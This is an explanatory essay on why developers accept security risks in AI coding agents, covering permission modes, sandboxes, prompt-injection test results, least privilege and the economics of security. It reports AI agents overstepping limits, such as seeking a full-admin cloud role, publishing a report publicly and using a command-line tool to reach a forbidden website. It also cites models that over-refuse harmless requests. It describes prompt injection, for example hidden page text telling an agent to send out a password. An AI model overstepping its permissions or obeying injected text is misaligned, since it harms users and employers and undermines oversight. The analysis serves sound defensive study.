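# When users trade security for capability in choosing AI tools

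## What it means to trade security for capability

People who choose an AI tool for work often have to weigh what it can do against what it puts at risk. A tool that reads a company's files, runs commands and logs in to other services can get more done than one that only answers questions, but it can also do more harm when it makes a mistake or an attacker gains control of it. Some users may knowingly accept that extra danger to get a more useful tool, while others may end up with it for different reasons. Capability here means what an AI tool can get done for its user, including how much it can do without supervision. A known risk is a security weakness that the user or organisation had heard of or acknowledged before choosing the tool.

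Suppose a developer at an insurance company has a week to move an old billing program to a new database. Her employer has approved an AI assistant that works inside her code editor. It sees the file she has open and suggests changes, which she makes herself. A colleague recommends a stronger tool, a coding agent. This is an AI agent for software work, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. The agent could read the whole program, write the new version, run the tests and fix what fails while she does something else. It would need access to her files, a command line on her laptop and her credentials (the passwords and keys to the company's systems) to do this.

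Many developers now face this choice. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026 (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

The agent could harm the developer's company through overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives an example from its own offices in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An employee asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control, and an automatic check stopped it. The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses a simulated agent that starts such actions without any request from the user.

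An outsider could also misuse the developer's agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, file or message that an AI system reads and wrongly obeys. If the agent looks up the new database's manual on a page that an attacker has altered, it might find a hidden instruction to send her password to an outside address. It could comply because it has the password and a network connection. The approved assistant never sees the password, so the worst it could do with the same page is suggest bad code, which she might notice.

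One of the protections that agent makers offer is the permission prompt, a request that the user approve an action before the agent carries it out. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. A user can instead turn on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking each time. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Its bypass mode turns off all but a few permission checks.

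A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach or damage. A sandbox that blocks outside addresses prevents the agent from sending a password to them, even if the user has approved the command. Anthropic's engineers describe sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Bypassing permissions takes no upkeep but gives no protection.

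The protection a user gets often depends on the default, the setting that applies when the user changes nothing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) contrasts two coding agents. Aider comes with no sandbox, while OpenAI's Codex runs in a container cut off from the network. An opt-in protection is a safeguard that stays off until the user or an administrator turns it on.

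### Three choices that affect security

The developer has to decide which model or vendor to use, which account or channel to use to reach it, and how much access to grant it. She can give up security in any of these decisions.

Models differ in how well they resist attack. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, prompt injections succeeded in 19% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and in 0.09% on average against Anthropic's newest models in bypass mode. Anthropic has an interest in that comparison, but if the real gap is close to that size, the choice of vendor can matter more than the settings. Developers pick models deliberately. Among the 203 coding-agent users whom Wu and colleagues surveyed in August and September 2026, 73% matched models to the difficulty of the task and 27% usually kept the tool's default model.

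When staff use an AI model through their employer's account, the employer can set terms with the vendor and keep records of use, but it usually has no such control when they use the same model through a personal account. Shadow AI means AI tools that people use for work without their employer's approval. It is a form of shadow IT, which covers any unapproved hardware, software or online service used for work. Shadow AI is harder to detect on personal phones and computers, which many employers allow for work under "bring your own device" (BYOD) policies. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations, only one of which reported no shadow AI. Some buyers go further and bypass official services by using "shadow APIs". *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes these as unofficial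 services that resell access to well-known models to buyers who cannot verify which model is answering.

Users may decide dozens of times a day how much access to give an agent. Of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write rules. A single click on "always allow" widens the agent's access, and the products had no systematic way to narrow it again. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 of 290 incident reports involved users who had turned on auto-approve. These reports cannot give the rate of harm because they leave out users who turned on auto-approve and lost nothing.

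The developer can take a risk in one of these decisions but not in another. She could use the approved vendor through the company's account and still give the agent the password to the live customer database. Or she could paste a harmless question into an unapproved chatbot, which breaks the rules but exposes very little.

### The test of a knowing trade

A user knowingly trades security for capability when they know of the risk, have a safer option, and choose the riskier one for what it can do.

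Users' knowledge of the risk has to be fairly specific. The developer meets the condition if she understands that an agent with her password might leak it, but not if she only has a vague sense that AI has security problems. People adopted the AI agent OpenClaw despite public warnings about its security, but the warnings don't prove that users had read them, so it is harder to say whether those users made a trade. Users' confidence is also weak evidence that they understand the risk. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, 73% of whom believed that they fully understood their agents' behaviour. In the 18 interviews before the survey, almost half of the participants described partial understanding or none.

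The safer option has to be one that the person could have used and that would have done at least part of the job. Her employer's assistant counts, and so does the same agent inside a sandbox.

The third condition is hard to define because capability and convenience overlap. An agent that works unattended all night does more than one that waits for an answer at every step, so a user who turns off prompts for that reason wants capability, while one who does it because clicking is tedious wants convenience. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave both reasons, complaining that prompts defeat the point of being faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". It would help to know whether the same person accepts a sandbox that lets the agent run without interruptions, since someone who wanted only uninterrupted work would have no further reason to refuse the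 protection.

Strongly preferring a tool does not necessarily mean trading security for capability, as a dispute at Amazon shows. About 1,500 employees endorsed the formal adoption of Claude Code, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*, a summary of reporting by Business Insider, while company policy steered them towards Kiro, Amazon's own coding assistant. Kiro runs on Anthropic's Claude models, so the dispute was about the tool built around the model. TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026) reported that engineers said the restrictions disrupted their workflow and slowed development. Amazon later opened Claude Code and Codex to its staff, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*. The engineers wanted a tool they found more useful than Kiro, and they asked for permission to use it, which is different from going around the rule.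 Their complaints do not establish that Claude Code was less secure or that anyone had accepted a risk to get it.

Few studies can check all three conditions at once. Surveys and interviews record stated preferences, what people say they would choose. Usage records show revealed preferences, what people actually choose, but usually don't record what the user knew. Stated and revealed preferences can differ. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% of respondents said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data. In the separate sample of Wu and colleagues, 21% said they often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review. Economists also measure how much users value a protection by their willingness to pay, the most they would pay for it.

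Much of this research concerns privacy rather than security. Security is protection against attack, leak and damage, while privacy is control over who uses one's data. If the vendor keeps the developer's code and trains a model on it under terms she accepted, she has lost some privacy without a security breach. If an injected instruction wipes the billing database, her company has suffered a security failure that may involve no personal data. The theft of a customer file is a failure of both security and privacy. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists "secure and resilient" and "privacy-enhanced" as separate characteristics. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, used that framework to sort Reddit discussions of seven chatbots and found that users described trading privacy for usefulness. That finding applies only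 partly to agents, because people who share data with a company usually know they are doing so, whereas a break-in is a chance event whose likelihood and size they can hardly estimate.

### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that users don't know about the danger. If so, they should change their behaviour when they learn of it, while users who are knowingly making a trade should carry on. The survey by Wu and colleagues counts against simple ignorance. Among developers aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of agent action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. But a developer who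 has heard of an incident elsewhere may not recognise the danger in a command she is asked to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt for "python3 setup.py", which looks routine. Approving it lets the agent run any code in the script.

Habituation is the loss of attention to a warning after seeing it many times. A habituated person would become less vigilant over a run of prompts, even though neither the danger nor what they know had changed. Anthropic reports a pattern like this from a study in which it showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each during a coding session. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company used the result to argue for its own automatic reviewer, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Salerno and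 colleagues found a milder sign of habituation, with a third of respondents saying they had become less careful about requests over time. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences.

Users may also choose a riskier tool because it is cheaper or more convenient. If a safer tool costs the same and takes no more effort, and users still pick the riskier one because it does more, capability is the better explanation. In the interviews by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, leaders stressed that public AI tools were free or cheap and already on everybody's phone, while approved ones needed a budget.

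Employees who have no approved alternative do not meet the second condition of the test. Their use of unapproved tools should drop off once the employer supplies a comparable one, but at several of the Australian organisations it did not. Leaders attributed this partly to gaps in what the approved tools could do, which fits staff knowingly trading security for capability, and partly to inertia, which does not. This is the leaders' account of their staff's motives, and they also attributed most data breaches to staff who did not realise what counted as sensitive.

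Finally, the harm may fall on somebody else. Economists call the effect of a choice on people who didn't make it an externality. If this drives the behaviour, users should be more careful when they would bear the loss themselves. The available evidence is mixed. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31% of respondents said they were more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects, although their employer would bear much of the damage at work, perhaps because they were thinking of the blame. Wu and colleagues found that developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure other people, approved six of seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. Users can also trade security for capability knowingly when the risk falls on others. The insurance developer may understand the risk and take it because she has a deadline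 to meet and the data at risk belongs to customers.

### Why it matters for safeguards left to users

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Clear information helps people who do not know the risk, and fewer, better-timed prompts help people who have stopped reading them. An employer can supply a missing tool, pay for a safer one, or hold whoever takes the risk responsible for the damage. These remedies do little for users who knowingly trade security for capability. These users will switch off a protection that gets in their way, so optional safeguards will be least effective for the people who demand the most from their agents.

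Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with closer checks or extra safeguards, and found none. These developers tended to approve more without close review, and greater autonomy had no significant association with the use of any safeguard.

Vendors can instead change the default. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the starting setting for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, so people who never open the settings get an automatic reviewer. Users can still work without checks by choosing bypass mode, but it is uncertain how many are determined to do so. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant agents more autonomy, in more than half of the answers they wanted agents with firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo them.

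## Whether more capable AI tools are less secure

A user can trade security for capability only if the more capable tool is also the less secure one. That depends on the model, which reads text and decides what to do next, and on its access, which is whatever the user lets it reach, such as files, accounts, commands and network connections. The two usually come together, but the insurance developer could put a stronger model behind her approved assistant without granting new access, or give her passwords to a weak model.

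### What it costs to defend a model

A model resists prompt injection by not obeying instructions in the material it reads. The crudest way to do this is to ignore anything that looks like an instruction, but ordinary documents are full of such text, including requests in customers' emails and commands in manuals. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, June 2026), a study from the University of Illinois and Amazon, measured how much legitimate content models lose this way.

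The researchers inserted harmless questions into documents and gave models ordinary tasks that involved those documents. In one case, the user wants a list of every university mentioned in a text, and the inserted question is which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has responded to the inserted question instead of the user's request. If it adds Stanford to the list, it has correctly treated the question as part of the text. If it leaves Stanford out, it has ignored the question and the list is incomplete. Earlier tests gave the second and third responses the same score because the attack fails in both.

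This study measures security as the share of cases in which the model did not obey the inserted text, and fidelity as the share in which the model did not ignore it. None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting did very well on both. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had the highest fidelity, at 96.5%, but only 47.8% security. With SecAlign, a defence that trains a model to follow the user's instruction over any in the data, its security rose to 99.3% but its fidelity fell to 71.0%, which means it ignored the inserted text in 29% of cases. If an insurer used the defended model to translate letters from customers, some of the customers' requests could be left out of the translations without anybody noticing.

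These two figures overstate the defence's drawbacks. Fidelity counts only omissions, so an undefended model's score does not fall when it answers the inserted question and neglects its real task. With SecAlign, the share of cases in which Llama treated the text as data rose from 57.1% to 70.1%.

Within a model family, larger models mostly improved on either security or fidelity and did worse on the other. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version had higher fidelity but somewhat lower security than its 8-billion-parameter version. Claude's large Opus model had higher security than the small Haiku model (85.2% versus 69.3%) but lower fidelity (67.7% versus 77.3%). Longer reasoning mainly improved security. At the high setting, security was 12.6 points higher on average than with little or no reasoning, while fidelity was 0.9 points lower.

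Hermon and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but a likely one is that models of different sizes are trained separately, and the maker may train one to be more cautious and another to be more complete. A reasoning setting does not change the trained model, but gives it more steps in which to detect that a question came from the document, which helps it avoid obeying the question. The model must still either keep the text or drop it, and extra reasoning did not improve that choice.

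The researchers improved a smaller Llama model with SecAlign by training it to prefer handling suspicious text as data over ignoring it. On an editing task outside this training, the share of inserted texts it ignored fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it still obeyed only about 1%. In a separate test with 252 tool-using scenarios, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all beat the undefended Llama 3.3 70B on both measures. So the trade-off between security and capability is not inevitable, although the study used prepared questions rather than attackers who adapt to a defence.

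Some conflict would remain even with excellent training, because a model cannot always tell whether a passage is hostile. If dropping a harmless passage costs C_fid and obeying a hostile one (a hijack) costs C_sec, the model should drop a passage when the probability that it is hostile exceeds C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec). If those costs are $1 and $99, the threshold is 1%. For a translation service that loses $9 from an omission and $1 from a hijack, the threshold is 90%. A maker that ships one setting to all customers will therefore be too cautious for some and too lax for others. The cost of a hijack depends largely on what the model can access.

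*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), an August evaluation from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models and found a similar trade-off. Models that better resisted jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get a model past its own rules, tended to refuse more harmless requests (a correlation of −0.39 between jailbreak resistance and the score for answering harmless requests). Claude 3.5 had the best score for safe behaviour, 99.3 out of 100, but refused about one in three harmless requests. Refusals reduce what a tool can do, so protection and capability conflict here, though only moderately.

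Model size had little effect on security beyond a certain point. In the Qwen3.5 family, the overall score for safety, security and privacy rose by 14 points between 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, and by only 3 more up to 27 billion. Training method mattered much more. One method of training a small Llama model to reason by copying a stronger model's answers cut its score for withstanding misleading changes of wording from 56.9 to 2.6. Another copying method did far less damage.

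Deniz and colleagues found that privacy scores were almost independent of the other scores. The overall score rose by 3.8 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, while the privacy score fell from 91.1 to 69.4. Privacy fell by at least two points between generations in five of the seven model families they followed. But Grok 4 improved slightly on both privacy and the overall score, and the researchers attribute the losses to choices about training and data rather than to capability itself. An employer that upgrades to a newer model could lose some privacy without anyone deciding to give it up.

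### Whether stronger models are easier to hijack

Some of the most capable models resisted attacks best in a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, and Anthropic's own models scored best. Trajectory Labs ran each model ten times through 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

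| Model and tool | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models in Claude Code | Bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full Access | 19.03% |

Codex's Auto-review mode corresponds to auto mode, and its Full Access mode corresponds to bypass mode. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most capable of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and ran at its highest reasoning setting, so the test also shows that a capable model can be easy to hijack. Trajectory Labs connected both tools to a browser through its own software, which lacked safeguards that the companies' browser extensions include. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

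Other rankings also put recent leading models near the top, but they disagree on the order. *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 ranking by PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, tested 22 models on office tasks. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5, 33.3% against GPT-5.6 Sol, and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. Opus 5 was close to immune in another test, so success rates depend on the test as much as on the model.

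Even closely related models can rank differently for security in different tests. In Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 (the developer's report on the model's testing), an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, and against the less capable Terra and Luna 30.4% and 43.9% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own results, which are in the opposite order, at 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

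Studies that compare many models find only a weak link between capability and resistance to attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The researchers included staff from several companies whose models were tested. Models with higher scores on a difficult science test were hijacked slightly less often, but with so few models the correlation (−0.31) could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had almost the same science score, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. The researchers concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability.

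*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly weak correlation (−0.28) in command-line tasks, and some strong models did badly against attacks. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often carried out the attacker's instructions alongside the user's. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of the runs under attack, so a user who judged it by the finished work would have seen little wrong.

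*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) found that, among four models, the more capable ones tended to be more vulnerable. It attributes this to their skill at following complex instructions, which also makes them easier to manipulate with such instructions. That could be true of models whose makers have not trained them to recognise whose instructions to follow. But four models are too few to support a general rule, and the larger comparisons do not support one either.

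### Why access creates most of the conflict

How easily a model can be hijacked can depend on the setting in which it runs. VentureBeat reported, citing Anthropic's figures, that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 cases in which an attack had worked in a bare command-line setup, using the same models in Claude Code or Codex. Only 22.4% of the attacks worked again.

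Access also determines how much harm a successful attack does. Suppose the insurance developer wants an agent to handle the messages customers send her team when the billing program gets a bill wrong.

With no access, the model can only comment on what she pastes in. If she lets it read the mailbox, it can find the complaints itself, but anyone who knows the address can then send it text. At this stage, a hostile message could do little more than distort a summary. Once the agent can run commands, it can reproduce a faulty bill and correct the program. But if a message misleads it or it makes a mistake, it could also delete billing records or open the file that holds her passwords. Internet access lets it read the new database's manual and send a test file to the supplier. It also exposes the agent to web pages written by strangers and gives it a way to send customer records out.

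Each permission gives an agent access that it can use for both useful work and harm, and the permissions are more dangerous in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) attributes the danger to agents processing untrusted content while they have authority to use consequential tools. An agent with access only to the mailbox processes untrusted content but lacks that authority. The developer's agent has all three permissions, so it has that authority as well as the untrusted content, and it can also send data out.

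A better model lowers the chance that a hostile message works, but it does not change what the agent can access. If an agent received 1,000 hostile messages, each with an independent 0.09% chance of success (the average rate for Anthropic's models in bypass mode), the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 59%. Most real attacks are probably cruder than those in the test, so the true risk could be much lower, though not zero.

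Broad access also makes it easier for an agent to overreach, even when no one is attacking it. Auto mode stopped two such cases inside Anthropic. In one, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. In the other, an agent queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs.

A stronger model can find more uses for the same permissions. During Anthropic's internal trials, Opus 5 used a command-line tool to open a website that its approved web tool could not reach, although its instructions forbade this. A weaker model might have stopped when the web tool failed. A user who upgrades the model without changing its permissions may therefore be allowing more than before.

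#### Removing one permission

Suppose the developer takes away the agent's internet access and leaves it able to run commands and to read mail but not send it. The agent can no longer send a test file to the supplier, so she has to do that herself. A hostile message can no longer make it send customer records to a stranger either. Both the task and the risk depended on the agent's ability to send files out, so switching to a stronger or weaker model would not bring either back. The agent could still delete billing records. To prevent that, she would have to stop it from running commands, and then it could no longer do the repairs.

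She could also open the connection only to the supplier's address. The agent could still do the task with most of the risk removed, though it might send the supplier the wrong file. Security engineers call this least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its work requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that agents typically have access to every tool, whether or not the current task needs it. Removing permissions that an agent never needs reduces risk without reducing capability, though the user has to find them first.

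*PRISM* (2026) tested how much access an automatic method could remove. The method switched tools off to find which ones a task needed, and cut the permissions in each role by 78.3%. This reduced the share of the system that a compromised agent could damage from 100% to 15.9%. Agents with the reduced permissions completed 78.2% of their tasks, though some of the tasks they failed might have failed with full access too.

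Narrow permissions are hardest to set for open-ended work, where nobody knows in advance what the agent will need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents are valuable because they can act flexibly, which tempts developers to grant broad access from the start. It recommends judging any method of limiting access by the legitimate actions it blocks and the burden it puts on users, as well as the attacks it prevents.

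The model therefore accounts for the smaller part of the conflict. Defences cause some text to be dropped and some requests to be refused, but training can reduce both, and a buyer can often find a model that is both stronger and harder to hijack. The larger part comes from the access a task requires, because any model that can send a file can also send the wrong one. A developer is accepting a security risk if she gives a model her mailbox, a command line and an open internet connection, and knows what the three make possible together. Insisting on the strongest model does not by itself mean she is accepting one.

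## Economic explanations for accepting a security risk

A developer who gives an agent her mailbox, a command line and an internet connection may be making a good bargain for herself and a bad one for her employer. The difference comes from how much of a possible loss would fall on her. A user gains from accepting a tool if

B > p × s × L

where B is the tool's benefit to the user, p is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss, and s is the share of the loss that the user bears.

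As a hypothetical example, suppose the agent saves the insurance developer $300 worth of time a week, and each week it has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a $2 million loss. She would bear 2% of that loss, perhaps through a missed bonus or a damaged career. The expected loss is $1,000 a week, and her share of it is $20, so on average she gains $280 a week by using the agent. Her firm bears the other $980, so together they lose an average of $700 a week.

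She would refuse the agent only if she bore more than 30% of the loss. The result also depends on her keeping all the time she saves. If she kept 2% of the benefit and bore 2% of the loss, she would gain $6 and risk $20, so she would refuse the agent, as the firm would want.

The same gap affects her choice of protections. Suppose a sandbox removes 90% of the risk but takes an hour a week to maintain, and her time is worth $60 an hour. With the sandbox, she and the firm together gain $140 a week instead of losing $700. But her own gain falls from $280 to $238, because she does all the upkeep to prevent a loss that falls mostly on the firm, so she is better off without the sandbox if it is optional.

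Experience is unlikely to change her mind, because at these odds the loss would happen about once in 38 years and most people in her position would never see it. A firm with 500 such developers should expect one such loss roughly every four weeks.

### When somebody else bears the loss

Anderson and Moore (2006) argue in *The Economics of Information Security* that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. Card fraud is their best-known example. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to refund the money or show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to moral hazard, which is carelessness by people who do not expect to bear the consequences.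 British bank staff grew careless because they knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously.

The economist Hal Varian observed that a consumer might pay $20 for antivirus software to stop a virus from wiping his own disk, but not to stop it from using his computer to attack Microsoft's website.

AI agents can impose losses on others faster than a careless person can. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares a clerk who misreads a web page and places one bad order with a purchasing agent that misreads it and places forty before anyone checks. The harm may fall on suppliers, rivals and, if the product is safety-critical, workers, none of whom chose to use the agent. Deciding who should pay is also hard, because the page, the model, the permission to place orders and the infrequent reviews all contributed to the harm.

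AI providers also have divided incentives. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells one AI model to several competing firms, which bear the cost of any accidents it causes. The provider may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry as a whole, because its fees capture only part of a safer model's value. Competition generally leads the customer firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. The analysis covers lesser errors such as bad advice. It assumes that extra safety never makes the AI less useful, so it cannot show what happens when security and capability conflict.

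### Advice that costs more than it saves

Herley (2009), a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users who ignore security advice are usually right to do so. He assumed that users compare the effort of following advice with the harm it would prevent, and that they care about the average harm, while security experts talk about the worst case. On this view, advice is worth following only if the effort of following it is less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in the probability of harm and H is the harm to each victim.

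His clearest example is phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving up their passwords. About 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year, so if each victim spent ten hours clearing up, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, so this defence would take 164 times as much time as the attack, even if it worked perfectly. Financial losses were at most 33 cents per American user per year, and banks absorbed almost all of them.

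Herley found no evidence that a browser warning about a site's security certificate had ever saved a user from harm, and concluded that practically all such warnings were false alarms.

Permission prompts resemble those warnings if nearly all of them concern harmless actions. In the invented example, the developer's share of the expected loss is $20 a week, which is worth 20 minutes of her time. If reading prompts carefully took longer than that, she would be worse off doing it, even if it removed the whole risk. For her and the firm together, careful reading would be worth up to 16 hours and 40 minutes a week. The phishing advice, by contrast, left everyone combined worse off. The developer's choice not to read carefully is just as rational as ignoring that advice, but other people bear most of the expected loss.

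This theory is about saving effort, so it better explains why users skip prompts than why they want a more powerful model. The fact that people ignore useless advice is also limited evidence for the theory, because they may not have weighed the advice up and might ignore useful advice just as readily.

Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested this with a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money. They offered participants two-factor authentication, an extra login step using a code sent to their phone. They told participants the chance that a hacker would empty the account (1%, 20% or 50%) and the share of hacks the extra step would prevent (50% or 90%). They valued participants' time at $4.97 an hour to calculate who would gain from the protection.

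Only 48% of participants made the most profitable choice in the first round, although they knew the odds and would bear the whole loss. The share was 63% in the groups with the highest risk, where the protection was always worth having, and 33% in those with the lowest risk, where it was never worth having. The other two-thirds of the lowest-risk groups took on more security than was profitable, whereas Herley would expect people to reject the extra security.

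Herley's argument could hold even if many individuals make mistakes, because it concerns whole populations and errors in opposite directions may cancel out, but in the lowest-risk groups they did not. Participants improved with practice, and 58% chose correctly when they played again. They also tended to repeat their first decision, which alone explained about 35% of the variation in their second. A developer who turns on auto-approve on her first day might keep it on for the same reason, however the risk changes.

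### A limited budget for compliance

Herley also noted that users have limited effort to give, an idea he took from *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008). Beautement and colleagues interviewed 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees' decisions depended mainly on the drawbacks and benefits they expected for themselves. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a threshold, after which their compliance declines.

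The theory assumes that the burden adds up across tasks. The developer might read an agent's tenth prompt carefully on a quiet morning, but approve it at a glance on a day when she has already changed two passwords and waited for a security update. In *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse writes that the burden includes mental effort, delay and having to restart interrupted work, and that the burden people perceive matters more than the one a manager could measure. Sasse also lists workarounds, including devices that jiggle a computer's mouse so that the screen never locks.

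*"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) drew on interviews with 126 employees and found that people broke security rules mainly because the rules conflicted with productive work. Coding agents can create a lot of this conflict. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, some users turn on auto-approve because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed commercial agents and found that the only alternative to answering prompts is often an automatic reviewer that users can barely control. Users who are tired of prompts may therefore have few ways to reduce the effort and still keep some protection.

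Nobody can observe a compliance budget directly, so it can explain almost any refusal after the fact. An approval looks the same whether it comes from habit, fatigue or, as Salerno and colleagues suggest, pressure to deliver. But the theory predicts that if an employer relieved the developer of an unrelated chore, such as monthly password changes, she should have more patience for the agent's prompts. Habituation predicts no difference, because she would have stopped noticing the prompts.

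Some people who reach their limit still look for other ways to stay secure. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, drew on 118 interviews at a multinational company and found that employees who could not work with the official measures devised their own, a third response besides complying and not complying. The developer might refuse a slow company sandbox but give the agent a copy of the billing database instead of the live one. This is consistent with the budget, because she would be putting her limited effort where she thinks it does most good. Researchers who count only broken rules will therefore overstate how much protection people give up, although Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it in this way.

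### Markets where buyers cannot see security

These theories assume that users have at least a rough idea of the risk. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed what can happen when buyers cannot judge what they are buying. His example was the used car market, where sellers know which cars are bad (the "lemons") and buyers do not.

Suppose the quality of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. If the going price is 1, only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who refuses to pay 1. If the price falls, the best remaining cars leave the market too, and the average car is again worth less to a buyer than the price. No cars are sold at any price, although every sale could benefit both sides.

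Anderson and Moore applied this to software. Buyers have no reason to believe vendors' claims that their products are secure, so they will not pay extra for security. Vendors then have little reason to spend money on it, especially because customers reward them for adding new features and reaching the market first.

Buyers of AI tools can judge part of the tools' quality, so the market has not collapsed as the used-car market does in Akerlof's model. A developer can tell within a day whether an agent finishes her work, but not how often a hostile web page would hijack it. Competition should therefore improve agents' capabilities faster than their resistance to attack. A buyer who ends up with a capable but insecure agent has not knowingly traded security for capability, because she never saw the difference in security.

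Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) rejects the comparison with used cars because sellers of security may know no more than buyers. It instead proposes a "Market for Silver Bullets", in which neither side can tell what works. It cites a survey in which nearly all companies rated their security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely.

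Anderson and Moore had already accepted that many vendors do not know how secure their software is. Their main conclusion still holds, because buyers will not pay for security they cannot recognise, whatever the seller knows. The objection matters more for the remedies Akerlof suggested, which include guarantees, brand names and licensing. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, but a vendor that does not know how often its agent fails cannot safely price one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that regulators would first have to require standard incident reports and auditable records, so that insurers could quantify the risk.

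AI vendors test their models, so they know more than the silver-bullet account suggests. But their results can conflict, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's did for the GPT-5.6 models, and a careful buyer could read both and still not know which model to choose.

### The privacy calculus and its critics

Privacy researchers often explain disclosure with a theory called the privacy calculus. It assumes that people weigh what they expect to gain by sharing information against what they expect to lose, and share it if the gain is larger. The developer might upload her code to an AI service because a better answer is worth more to her than keeping the code private. Of the four theories, this one comes closest to describing a knowing trade of protection for capability, although it concerns privacy rather than security.

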